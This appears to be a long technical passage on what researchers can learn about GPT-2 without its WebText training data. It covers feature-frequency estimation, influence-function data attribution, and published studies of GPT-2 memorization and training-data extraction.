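Templeton and colleagues classified a feature as dead if it did not activate on any of 10 million tokens. About 65 percent of the features in their largest dictionary were dead by this definition. By the rule of three, such a feature could still be active on up to three in every 10 million tokens. If a feature did not activate in a sample of 130 million tokens, the upper limit on its frequency would be about one in 43 million. WebText has roughly 9 billion tokens, so that feature could still be active on about 200 of them.

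This limit can be much weaker if a feature's activations cluster within documents. It is safest to apply the rule to documents rather than tokens. A feature that is never active in any of the 260,000 documents is probably present in fewer than 3/260,000 of WebText's documents, or about 90 out of 8 million. If it is active on 50 tokens in each of those, the total is about 4,600 tokens, far more than 200.

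The rule also applies to only one feature at a time. Among 1,000 features whose true frequency was exactly 3/N, about 50 would by chance never occur in the sample. A limit that holds for all 25,000 features in a dictionary at once, with 95 percent confidence, is about 13/N.

### The missing ends of long documents

More counting can't make up for text that isn't in the sample. WebText's documents average about 1,100 tokens, so if OpenAI cut the sample's documents at 1,024 and they now average 500, the sample represents only about 45 percent of WebText's text. The frequency over whole documents is

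p = 0.45 p₁ + 0.55 p₂

where p₁ is the frequency in the part that OpenAI kept and p₂ the frequency in the part beyond the cut. Only p₁ can come from the sample. For a feature that is three times as common beyond the cut, such as one for reader comments, the true frequency would be about 2.1 times the sample's.

A researcher could estimate the missing ratio from OpenWebText by cutting its long documents at the same point and comparing the feature's frequency before and after the cut, then apply that ratio to p₁. This still relies on the replica, but only for how the feature's frequency varies within a document, which may differ less between the corpora than its overall frequency does. If OpenAI instead left long documents out of the sample, the researcher should compare short documents with long ones.

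Two other assumptions are harder to check: that OpenAI chose the sample's documents at random, and that GPT-2 processes them as it does the documents it trained on. The second assumption should be nearly true for most features, but a feature that responds to passages GPT-2 has memorised would be less active on held-out text, so the sample would underestimate its frequency in the training data.

### Parts of GPT-2 that track word frequency

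*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) studied a part of GPT-2 small whose function is related to frequency. This part, called a bias, is a fixed list of 768 numbers that the model adds to its activations just before it predicts the next token. GPT-2 scores each possible token by multiplying the resulting activations by the token's own list of numbers and adding up the results, so the bias changes a given token's score by the same amount in every text.

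They found that the bias mostly boosts common tokens, with a correlation of 0.78 between the size of the boost and a token's frequency rank. They also averaged GPT-2 small's predictions over 5,000 sequences and compared the result with the corpus's word frequencies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.14 with the bias and 0.83 without it. In the two largest GPT-2 models, removing the bias raised the divergence only from 0.14 to 0.17, so those models must handle word frequency mainly in some other way.

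Kobayashi and colleagues wrongly state that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on OpenWebText, and they used OpenWebText for both the sequences and the word frequencies. The mistake probably doesn't affect their main conclusion. Removing the bias changes the divergence far more than OpenWebText's errors in the frequencies of common words are likely to, and a rank correlation doesn't require exact frequencies. When they trained GPT-2 small further on abstracts of machine learning papers, the bias's correlation with word frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with those in OpenWebText fell only from 0.78 to 0.73. The bias clearly reflects the training text, but these figures can't show how much higher than 0.78 the correlation with WebText itself would be.

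Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) were more careful about the source in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They looked for neurons that move a model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens, which are a sensible fallback when the context gives little guidance. They did their main analysis on Pythia 410M because its training corpus, the Pile, is public. For GPT-2 small, they used a random 500 million tokens of OpenWebText as a proxy, explaining that they had no access to the training data.

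Their method starts with a direction in the space of token scores:

vᵢ = ln pᵢ − (average of ln p over the vocabulary)

where pᵢ is the frequency of token i. They replaced each final-layer neuron's activation with its average and recorded how much GPT-2's loss changed. They then repeated the measurement while holding the scores fixed along v. If much of the effect disappeared, the neuron had been working through token frequency. For some neurons in GPT-2 small, about 60 percent of the effect did. But these neurons changed the distance between GPT-2's predictions and the token frequencies much less than "entropy neurons" did, which adjust the model's confidence without favouring particular tokens.

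The choice of corpus could matter here because each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has equal weight in v, so errors in rare tokens count as much as errors in common ones. If a token occurs twice in the OpenWebText subset when WebText's frequency would imply six occurrences, its entry is off by ln 3, or 1.1. For comparison, a tenfold difference in frequency changes an entry by 2.3. Stolfo and colleagues' conclusion that such neurons exist in GPT-2 small doesn't depend on one token, and their Pythia results support it. A ranking of the individual neurons is less certain. Recomputing v from the held-out WebText sample would be a useful check and take little compute, although the rarest tokens might not occur in that sample.

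### Which frequencies are recoverable?

The table shows how precisely the sample could measure features of different frequencies, again assuming 130 million tokens. The last column is for features that activate on ten tokens in every document where they activate at all. The errors are percentages of the feature's frequency and include only random error.

| Frequency | Expected active tokens in the sample | Error if tokens were independent | Error with ten active tokens per document |
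|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 130,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,300 | 3% | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 130 | 9% | 28% |
| 1 in 10 million | 13 | 28% | 88% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.3 | 88% | Over 200% |

We can therefore use the sample to estimate frequencies down to about one in a million for the parts of documents it includes. This is enough for many purposes. If Anthropic's rule applies to GPT-2, concepts on the borderline of being included in a 25,000-feature dictionary each occur thousands of times in the sample.

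OpenWebText is the better source, despite its bias, for features active on fewer than roughly one token in 10 million. A feature active on one token in 100 million would be active on about 90 tokens of OpenWebText, compared with one or two in the sample. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but it would probably have the right order of magnitude if the two corpora cover the feature's subject about equally. For a feature tied to a few websites or forums, even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

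Researchers without access to WebText can't determine exactly how often a feature occurred in it. For example, Radford and colleagues reported that a placeholder for rare words occurs 26 times in WebText. The public sample has about 3 percent of WebText's documents, so the expected number of occurrences there is less than one. The chance that the placeholder would not appear in the sample at all is over 40 percent, and a researcher who found it once would estimate a total of about 31.

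## Can a GPT-2 behaviour be traced to the documents that caused it?

Suppose GPT-2 continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and a researcher wants to know which web pages taught it to do so. Data attribution turns this into a question about a training run that never happened: how would the output change if OpenAI had left a particular page out? If f is the output of interest, such as the log probability of "Paris", the effect of document d is

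effect of d = f(A(D)) − f(A(D without d))

where A(D) is again the weights from training on WebText. Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for each document, or about 8 million runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated such effects from a single trained model by adapting the influence function, a technique from statistics.

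### The formula and its terms

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on document z of a model with weights θ. Let R(θ) be the average loss over all N training documents, and θ̂ the weights that minimise it. Instead of removing z, give it a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). At the new minimum, θ_ε, the gradient (the list of slopes with respect to each weight) is zero:

∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

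The gradient of R was zero at θ̂, so close to θ̂ it is approximately H(θ_ε − θ̂). H is the Hessian, the matrix of R's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Substituting this and solving for the change in the weights gives

θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N. Multiplying by the gradient of f turns the change in weights into a change in output, so

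effect of z ≈ −(1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the document pushes them in the direction −∇L. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as accounting for the "resistance" of the other training examples. One document can't move the weights far in a direction that would make the loss on those examples much worse. The gradient ∇f measures how much the output depends on each weight.

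A model with one weight, θ, illustrates the formula. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and its loss on a number z is ½(z − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4. If the output is θ itself, then ∇f and H are both 1, and the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula gives 6/5 = 1.2 as the effect of including the 10. The true effect is 1.5, because the mean of the other four numbers is 2.5. Removing one of 8 million documents would be a much smaller change than removing one of five numbers, so this kind of error would almost disappear.

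### A score for a page GPT-2 never saw

The formula can be applied to any text z, whether or not z was in the training set. It requires the finished weights, an estimate of the Hessian and the text of z, and anyone can compute a model's gradient on any text. In the example, the number 20 is not in the data, but its gradient is 4 − 20 = −16, so the formula gives an effect of 3.2. The 20 had no effect on the existing model, so 3.2 is only a prediction of how much the mean would rise if someone added 20 to the data. The actual rise would be about 2.7.

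Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, define influence as the change if a sequence "were added to the training set". For a page that was in WebText, the predicted effect of adding another copy is the same as the predicted effect of having included it. For a page that was not in WebText, only the prediction about adding it is meaningful. We therefore can't tell from a high score for an OpenWebText page whether GPT-2 learned from that page.

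A page from outside WebText can outrank a similar page that GPT-2 learned from, because training lowers a model's loss on the pages it sees, which usually makes their gradients smaller. The effect is probably slight for most of WebText, since GPT-2 underfit it, but could be large for passages GPT-2 memorised.

The formula also depends on the corpus through H, which is an average over the training documents. Without WebText, researchers have to estimate H from OpenWebText or the held-out sample. This is probably a smaller problem than the missing candidates, because the average depends less on exactly which pages are in the corpus than the list of candidates does.

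### Does the formula predict retraining?

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth, that it curves upwards in every direction, and that training has reached the minimum. At least the last two assumptions are false for language models. GPT-2 was underfit, so its training had certainly not reached a minimum. Researchers usually make H invertible by adding a constant to its diagonal, which is called damping.

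Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured why influence scores often disagree with real retraining. They found three main causes:

- Real retraining starts from random weights, while the formula describes a small adjustment to the finished ones.
- Damping keeps the adjusted weights close to the originals.
- In a model that hasn't finished learning, much of the change from retraining comes from the additional training and has nothing to do with the missing document.

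They found that the scores were a much better match for the effect of removing a document while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were. That is still useful for finding influential examples, but Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, which many interpretability researchers most want to explain.

Results on language models are mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test on models with GPT-2's architecture. They trained one model on the full training data and another after removing every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. For cases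 that only the first model got right, they checked whether the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained that construction or fact.

The results depended heavily on what the researchers were tracing. For constructions like "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences were hits. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", only 30 percent were, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts, the best method reached 35 percent on one corpus and 26 percent on another. Many of the misses were still related to the fact. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, such as Paris without France. The researchers had the complete training data, so attribution for GPT-2 would be unreliable even if OpenAI released WebText.

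### Searching OpenWebText for GPT-2's influences

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known attribution search on GPT-2 itself in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* They used the largest GPT-2 model, along with Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3 8B, and took their candidate documents from a random billion tokens of OpenWebText, about a ninth of the corpus.

The paper's main contribution was LoGra, a method that makes the search practical. A gradient has one number for each weight, so storing one for every candidate text would take too much space, and recomputing them for each question would take too long. The gradient for a weight matrix is built from two lists for each token in the text: the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. Every number in one list is multiplied by every number in the other, and the results are added up across tokens. LoGra shortens each list to 64 numbers before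 multiplying them. Some matrices in the largest GPT-2 have 1,600 inputs and 6,400 outputs, and so about 10 million weights, but the compressed gradient for such a matrix has only 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The program stores the compressed gradients once, then searches them for each new question to find those similar to the question's own.

On Llama 3, this made the scoring step almost 6,500 times as fast as with EK-FAC, the approximation to the Hessian that Grosse and colleagues had used. The compressed gradients took up 3.5 terabytes, and storage was the main reason Choe and colleagues stopped at a billion tokens.

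They tested accuracy by retraining, but only where they knew the training data. For GPT-2, they used a model they had trained further on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring training sequences, retrained, and measured how much worse the model predicted 50 test sequences. In another, they retrained on 100 random halves of the data and checked whether the summed scores of each half predicted the resulting model's performance. The rank correlation between prediction and result is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than the other methods they compared.

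For the original GPT-2, the researchers could only check the results by reading them. They had the model write a passage, found the OpenWebText texts with the highest scores for it, and compared them with the passage. The texts were often similar to it. For a passage about measuring inflation, the top results were articles on consumer prices and wages, and for one about whether AI will replace humans, they were articles on the same question. But for a passage about falling in love with robots, the top results were about political fundraising, a Wikipedia committee and six-hour working days.

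The successes show that the scores can find related text, which a keyword search can often do too, but not that GPT-2 learned from those articles. Choe and colleagues "anticipate that OWT largely overlaps" with the training data of all three models because WebText and OpenWebText share a curation process. They didn't check this for GPT-2, and the confirmed overlap is only 29 percent of WebText's documents. The overlap doesn't affect their claims about speed, but it matters for any claim that a particular article was responsible for what GPT-2 wrote.

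The failures are just as hard to interpret. Choe and colleagues suggest that the model's passage may have been incoherent, that a billion tokens may not include anything similar, or that the gradients may reflect properties people can't see. With GPT-2, a search may also fail because the responsible pages were in WebText but not in OpenWebText.

A researcher could test the scores without WebText. Since the score predicts the effect of adding a page, they could train GPT-2 briefly on a high-scoring page and see whether the passage becomes more likely, then do the same with pages chosen at random or by keyword search. This would show whether the scores work as predictions for GPT-2, although it wouldn't reveal which pages OpenAI used.

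### How many of the ten most influential pages could a search find?

Suppose we could rank all of WebText's documents by their influence on one GPT-2 output, and that each of the top ten had an independent 29 percent chance of being in OpenWebText. A perfect search of OpenWebText would find 2.9 of them on average. The chance of finding none would be 0.71¹⁰, or 3.3 percent, and a search would find all ten about once in 240,000 tries.

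The researcher wouldn't know which 2.9 they were. A search for the top ten always returns ten pages, so the remaining places would be filled by lower-ranked pages and pages that GPT-2 never saw.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Average number found | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Each page has an independent 29% chance | 2.9 | 3.3% |
| Each page has an independent 50% chance | 5.0 | 0.1% |
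| Five pages from each of two sites; each site has a 29% chance of being included | 2.9 | 50% |
| All ten pages from one site, which has a 29% chance of being included | 2.9 | 71% |
| Independent 29% chance, but the search covers only a billion tokens of OpenWebText | 0.3 | 72% |

The 29 percent figure is probably too low, since it leaves out pages whose extracted text differs between the two corpora. Those pages would still be useful for attribution because the two versions would have similar gradients.

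Independence is doubtful because pages that influence the same output tend to share a subject, a website or a format. If Gokaslan and Cohen's scraper failed on a site, all of that site's pages would be missing. Such clustering leaves the average at 2.9 but makes complete failure much more likely, as the third and fourth rows show. The most influential pages are also not a random sample of WebText. If the relevant pages are very short, for example, OpenWebText's minimum length would exclude nearly all of them.

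Ten documents may also be too few to explain much. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many sequences. Finding any particular page is therefore less important, and it may be more useful to ask which kinds of page were influential. A replica is better suited to answering that question.

### What is missing besides the text

GPT-2's weights are public but its training data is not, and most attribution research assumes the opposite. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what outsiders can do when a developer withholds the model. They found that a substitute model with the same general architecture could give useful attribution scores if the outsider had the full training data. They excluded the case of missing data because it would "more severely" undermine the definition of the task.

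Having the text alone would not be enough to reconstruct GPT-2's training either. A more faithful approach than the influence function, called unrolled differentiation, follows a document's effect through every later training step. With plain gradient descent, if z appeared at step k of T, its effect on the final weights is approximately

−(I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{k+1} H_{k+1}) (η_k / B) ∇L(z, θ_k)

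Here B is the batch size, η_t is the learning rate at step t (which scales how far the weights move), θ_k is the weights when the model reached z, H_t is the Hessian for the batch at step t, and I is the identity matrix. The factor on the right is the change z made to the weights, and each factor in brackets describes how a later step preserved or reduced that change.

OpenAI has published only one of these quantities, B. Without the data order, k is unknown, and so is the content of every later batch. Without intermediate checkpoints, nobody can compute ∇L(z, θ_k), because θ_k is unknown. Optimisers such as Adam also scale each update using running averages of past gradients, so the same page can move the weights by different amounts at different times. Reconstructing that scaling requires the optimiser's saved state. If the page appeared several times in training, there is an expression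 like this for each appearance.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) replaces the full calculation with one that takes less computation. But according to *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for attribution, this method and a newer one called MAGIC still need intermediate checkpoints. When only a model's final weights are public, researchers can apply these methods only to further training they do themselves. The methods can be very accurate in that setting, and *Bergson* reports a correlation of 0.983 for MAGIC on GPT-2 after further training on WikiText. That result is about how WikiText changed GPT-2, so it can't help explain what GPT-2 had already learned from WebText.

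*MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that checkpoints make a large difference. When MAGIC started from intermediate checkpoints of a 152-million-weight model and covered 100 training steps at a time, its LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. A simple comparison of gradients at one checkpoint scored near zero. Influence functions are more sophisticated, but they also use a single set of weights. Over a whole training run of a smaller model, MAGIC scored only 0.17 to 0.22, so even complete records might not be enough to trace a behaviour back through all of GPT-2's training.

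### Tracing a circuit in a model with open data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces the origins of induction heads in Pythia, a model family whose training text and data order are public. Induction heads are parts of a model that continue repeated patterns. If the text has contained "A B" and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. GPT-2 small also has induction heads, and interpretability researchers would like to do this kind of tracing for GPT-2.

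The score is an influence function with two changes. The loss on a test sentence is replaced by a measure of how strongly one chosen head promotes the correct next token in random sequences that repeat. The gradients and the Hessian are computed only for that head's weights, so that the score reflects the head rather than the model's general performance.

Chen and colleagues retrained the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million weights, from scratch using the original data order and settings. They saved checkpoints more often than the public release does to see when each head formed. In the smallest model, this happened between steps 1,000 and 1,999. They scored all 1,024,000 training samples from that period and selected the top 100,000.

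They then tested the scores by retraining the model. Blocking it from learning from the selected samples made the head form later or more weakly, and inserting extra copies made it form sooner. Removing or inserting the same number of random samples had little effect. The selected samples included XML and LaTeX files, computer code, database records and a meaningless string that repeated the same four letters.

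However, the models with and without the selected samples eventually reached similar induction scores. The head still developed to some extent when the researchers blocked a random 95 percent of the samples in the critical period. High-scoring samples from other stretches of training could also replace those in the critical period. Chen and colleagues conclude that these samples affected how fast the head formed, while the head itself came from the data as a whole. If so, no short list of pages caused the head, and leaving out one document would have made almost no difference.

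The samples' shared patterns mattered more than their exact content. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in 2,000 top samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16 percent, although the patterns came only from the smallest model.

In principle, the method can also trace SAE features, but so far Chen and colleagues have given only examples of high-scoring samples for them, without retraining. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends the idea to rules that combine several SAE features.

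Nobody could repeat the full experiment on GPT-2, because there are no checkpoints from the period when its induction heads were forming and no record of which text it was being trained on then. With only the final weights, a researcher can estimate which text would strengthen an induction head that has already formed. The general finding, that repetitive text speeds up the formation of induction heads, probably applies to GPT-2, and OpenWebText has enough repetitive text to study the effect in new models. But OpenWebText is a poor place to look for the particular pages that affected GPT-2. Extraction programs and cleaning rules often remove fragments of code, tables and repeated strings, so two pipelines are especially likely to differ in which of these they keep. The overlap between WebText and OpenWebText could be well below 29 percent for such pages.

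## What can be established about what GPT-2 memorized?

Attribution concerns everything that a page may have taught GPT-2. Memorization is narrower and concerns exact strings that the model can reproduce because they were in its training data. Saying that GPT-2 memorized a string combines three claims:

1. GPT-2 outputs the string.
2. The string was in WebText.
3. GPT-2 outputs the string because it was in WebText.

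Anyone can check the first claim with the public weights. The second is a fact about WebText, so establishing it requires the corpus or a good argument from other evidence. The third is about a training run without the string, so even the full text of WebText wouldn't settle it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that adds two numbers correctly. The sum may have been in the training data, but a model that has learned arithmetic would get it right anyway.

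The third claim is easiest to establish for strings that nobody could guess. A randomly generated UUID, an identifier that software uses to label things, contains 122 random bits, so a model that had never seen a particular UUID would have about one chance in 5 × 10³⁶ of producing it. If GPT-2 outputs a UUID that also appears on an old web page, it almost certainly learned the string from WebText.

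Most text is somewhere between a sum and a UUID. Morris and colleagues measure memorization of such text in bits:

M = max(0, log₂ p − log₂ q)

Here p is the probability that the tested model gives the whole string, and q is the probability given by a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a 20-token sentence a probability of 1/8, and the tested model gives each token 1/2. Encoding the sentence takes 60 bits with the reference model and 20 with the tested model, so M is 40 bits.

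Morris and colleagues used larger models trained on more text as references. The larger GPT-2 models would be poor references for GPT-2 small, because they trained on WebText too and may have memorized the same strings. Someone could instead remove every document containing a given string from OpenWebText, train a model of GPT-2's size on the rest, and use that as the reference. This would be an imperfect but practical substitute for retraining GPT-2 without the string.

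### OpenAI's own tests

Radford and colleagues looked for memorization in 2019, with access to all of WebText. They gave GPT-2 the first sentence and a half of the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in WebText. The model reproduced the speech when they always took the most likely next token. When they instead drew tokens at random according to GPT-2's probabilities, it usually drifted from the speech within 100 to 200 tokens.

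OpenAI's researchers also measured how much GPT-2 copies in general. They stored the eight-word sequences from WebText's training set in Bloom filters, which are compact tables for checking whether an item is in a set. Checking a Bloom filter always finds an item that is there, and they built these to give a false match at most once in 100 million checks. They then had GPT-2 continue articles from the WebText test set and compared its continuations with the real ones.

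In the median real continuation, 2.6 percent of the eight-word sequences also occurred in the training set. The share was below 1 percent for most of GPT-2's continuations, and over 30 percent of them had no match. If the continuations were 256 tokens long, like the examples in the paper, each had about 200 eight-word sequences. The median real continuation would then have shared about five with the training set, and most of GPT-2's at most one.

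Real articles contain quotations, stock phrases and passages reused from elsewhere, so some overlap with other web pages is expected. The test shows that GPT-2's typical output copies less than human writing. It can't rule out occasional long copied passages, because a median would hardly change if one passage in a thousand were copied word for word.

### The strings that OpenAI checked for outsiders

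*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) searched for those rare passages. Most of the team worked outside OpenAI, and the study is the main case in which outsiders had suspected matches checked against WebText.

They had the largest GPT-2 write three sets of 256-token passages, 600,000 passages in total, and ranked each set by six measures, which gave 18 rankings. Most of the measures favoured text that was unusually predictable for this model compared with a standard such as a smaller GPT-2 or an ordinary file-compression program. They took 100 passages from near the top of each ranking, skipping near-duplicates, for a total of 1,800 candidates.

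One of four researchers then searched the web for each candidate and counted it as memorized if a distinctive part matched a page exactly. The team also sent all 1,800 candidates to GPT-2's developers, who searched WebText for the 3-grams in each one. A candidate passed if all the 3-grams in its memorized part occurred close together in the training data. This check allows for small differences in how the text is divided into tokens, but it can produce false matches. For some strings, GPT-2's developers also searched the whole dataset to count exactly how often they occurred.

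The result was 604 memorized examples, or 33.5 percent of the candidates. In the best ranking, 67 percent of the candidates were memorized. These percentages measure how well the rankings find memorized text, not how often GPT-2 produces it. The 604 examples are 0.1 percent of all 600,000 passages, and that is a minimum because nobody checked the other 598,200.

*Quantifying memorization across neural language models* also calls the result a loose lower bound, but gives it as 0.00000015 percent of the dataset. This figure seems to come from dividing the number of examples by the number of bytes in WebText and misplacing the decimal point by one place. At 4.5 bytes per token, the 604 passages contain about 700 kilobytes, or 0.002 percent of WebText. The memorized parts are somewhat smaller, since not every passage was copied in full.

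News was the largest category, with 109 examples, followed by log files and error reports with 79. Licences and other legal notices accounted for 54. There were also 50 working web addresses, 35 random-looking strings such as UUIDs, and 31 pieces of computer code. Forty-six examples named individuals who weren't in the news, and 32 included contact details, half of them for private people. Some examples belong to more than one category.

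Carlini and colleagues could extend many of the passages well beyond 256 tokens, and one piece of code continued for 1,450 lines. Some of the text had since disappeared from the original pages and remained only in Google's cache. A new scrape would miss this text, but a replica from 2019 might still contain it.

Memorized pieces can also appear in passages that are false as a whole. GPT-2 wrote a news story about a real murder but named a victim of an unrelated shooting as the killer. The pieces came from different sources, so a search for the whole passage would find no match even though parts of it were in WebText.

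Failing to get a string out of GPT-2 is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it. GPT-2's most likely continuation of "3.14159" gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly, while its continuation of "pi is 3.14159" gave 799. Similarly, none of the 273 memorized examples that GPT-2 had generated from a few words of web text came back reliably from the same words, but nearly all did when the prompt included everything before the memorized part.

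### Repetition and model size

One document in WebText allowed a cleaner test of what makes a model memorize a string. The document, from the text-sharing site Pastebin, listed many Reddit addresses, some of them hundreds of times. Carlini and colleagues gave three sizes of GPT-2 the part that all the addresses share and recorded which full addresses each model produced in 10,000 attempts. If a model failed to produce an address, they also gave it the first six characters of the missing part. The table shows the addresses that the paper lists, and "with a hint" means the model needed those six characters.

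| Occurrences in the document | Largest GPT-2 | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | Yes | Yes | With a hint |
| 113 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 76 | Yes | With a hint | No |
| 72 | Yes | No | No |
| 64 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 56 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 51 | Yes | With a hint | No |
| 51 | Yes | With a hint | No |
| 35 | Yes | With a hint | No |
| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 17 | No | No | No |
| 17 | No | No | No |
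| 8 | No | No | No |

OpenAI confirmed that the counts are within 5 percent of the true ones. The largest model produced every address that occurred at least 33 times, while GPT-2 small produced none without a hint. Repetition isn't the only factor, since GPT-2 medium produced addresses that occurred 64 and 56 times but not the one that occurred 72 times. The threshold of about 33 applies only to these addresses, and the largest model memorized a random string of 87 characters from just ten occurrences.

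These results matter for interpretability because much of the field's work is on GPT-2 small. The 604 examples all came from the largest model, and some of the rankings favoured text that smaller GPT-2 models predicted less well. A study of memorization in GPT-2 small should therefore first check that the model can reproduce the string in question.

### What a match in OpenWebText is worth

Suppose GPT-2 generates a long, distinctive sentence, and a researcher thinks it equally likely that the model copied it from a single WebText page or made it up. The researcher then searches OpenWebText for the sentence.

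If GPT-2 copied the long sentence from WebText, the chance of finding it in OpenWebText is about 29 percent, based on the confirmed overlap between the corpora. That chance is close to zero if GPT-2 made the sentence up, so a match makes copying almost certain. Without a match, a starting probability of 50 percent that GPT-2 copied the sentence falls only to about 42 percent.

When a sentence that GPT-2 generates also appears on a web page, the match shows that the sentence existed independently of GPT-2. GPT-2 could only have learned it from WebText, so the match is evidence of memorization even if the model never trained on that page. The match doesn't show which page GPT-2 learned the sentence from. It is weaker evidence for short or formulaic sentences, which GPT-2 could produce without having seen them.

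A match on the current web could also be misleading, because the page might contain text generated with GPT-2. OpenWebText mostly avoids this problem, since Gokaslan and Cohen had finished collecting it by May 2019.

Finding no match is even less informative for the kinds of text that Carlini and colleagues often found, such as logs, code and random strings. Pastebin was the twelfth most common domain in WebText, but Gokaslan and colleagues may have filtered out many such pages that OpenAI kept.

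Testing whether GPT-2 completes passages from OpenWebText raises a different problem, because some passages are so predictable that a model would complete them correctly without having seen them. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large amounts of carefully deduplicated web text, the models completed passages from their training data about as often as new ones, so the correct completions came from general skill at predicting text. GPT-2 should have memorized more than these models did, because OpenAI removed duplicate documents from WebText but not strings that recur within or across documents.

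Researchers can use the held-out WebText sample to estimate how much of GPT-2's success at completing passages comes from general skill. Suppose GPT-2 completes 0.5 percent of OpenWebText passages exactly, but only 0.3 percent of similar passages from the sample. If memorization accounts for the difference and 29 percent of the OpenWebText passages were in WebText, GPT-2's rate on those passages is about 0.7 percentage points higher than on unseen ones. Differences in style or subject between the corpora could make this estimate too high or too low.

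### How many times did GPT-2 train on each page?

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText repeatedly, so the model processed an address that occurs 33 times in the corpus far more than 33 times. Carlini and colleagues report approximately 12 passes over the corpus, citing personal communication with GPT-2's developers.

A much higher estimate comes from *Pretraining a 124 M Parameter GPT 2 Language Model*, a 2020 account of an attempt to reproduce GPT-2 small. Its author believed that OpenAI had trained for 800,000 steps. With the published batch size and full-length sequences, that would be

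800,000 × 512 × 1,024 ≈ 419 billion tokens

or about 42 passes over 10 billion tokens. The same author gives the number of passes as 60. According to *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, a July 2026 blog post that also arrives at 42, the 60 refers to passes over the earlier author's own dataset. That is consistent with a dataset of about 7 billion tokens.

The origin of the 800,000-step figure is unclear. OpenAI never published the number of steps, and someone outside OpenAI wrote the 2020 account. The 2026 post calls the numbers "shaky". Twelve passes over 10 billion tokens would take only about 230,000 steps, so the two accounts can't both be right unless the average batch contained less than a third of the tokens that the published settings allow.

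Twelve is the better supported figure because it comes from the people who trained the model, but it is approximate and may not apply equally to all four sizes. GPT-2's performance is unlikely to show which figure is right either. In the 2026 post's experiments, a model that made two passes over about 3.2 billion tokens had a test loss of 3.326 nats, compared with 3.325 for one that made a single pass over twice as much text.

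An address that occurred 33 times in the training data came up about 400 times during the largest GPT-2's training if there were 12 passes, and about 1,400 times if there were 42. Carlini and colleagues use the term "eidetic memorization", which suggests photographic memory, for strings that occur in only a few documents. But the 87-character string occurred ten times in its single document, so the model was trained on it at least about 120 times. Their results don't show that GPT-2 could memorize a string after training on it once.

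### How GPT-2 recalls an idiom

Some phrases are so common that we can know WebText included them without seeing the corpus. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) uses English idioms to study recall without any training data. General knowledge of English would allow "water", "wine" or "juice" after "crying over spilt", so only someone who has learned the idiom would confidently choose "milk".

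The researchers set two conditions for a phrase. It must have only one correct last word whatever the surrounding text, and that word must be predictable only from the whole phrase. They took idioms from four collections and discarded any with fewer than four words. They also dropped an idiom if at least three of four language models could predict the last word from part of the phrase, or if that word was too similar in meaning to an earlier one, as in "raining cats and dogs". This left 814 idioms. GPT-2 medium completed 364 of them correctly and GPT-2 large completed 392. The researchers didn't test GPT-2 small.

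To trace how the prediction formed, the researchers converted the activations after each layer to word probabilities, which GPT-2 normally does only after the last layer. For idioms that a model completed correctly, the prediction formed in two stages. In GPT-2 large, the correct word rose almost to the top of the ranking by layer 20 of 36, but its probability stayed below 0.1. The probability then rose sharply, ending above 0.6 on average across the models. For other idioms and for Wikipedia text, the stages were less distinct, and the chosen word's final probability was about 0.2.

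Haviv and colleagues also tested GPT-2 medium on 100 idioms that it had completed, zeroing most of the feed-forward contributions in up to three consecutive layers at a time. Doing this to the first layer changed the prediction for every idiom. The effect fell steeply over the first ten layers, and changes to the upper layers rarely affected the predicted word. They conclude that the model retrieves memorized phrases in its early layers and that the later layers raise the probability of the predicted word.

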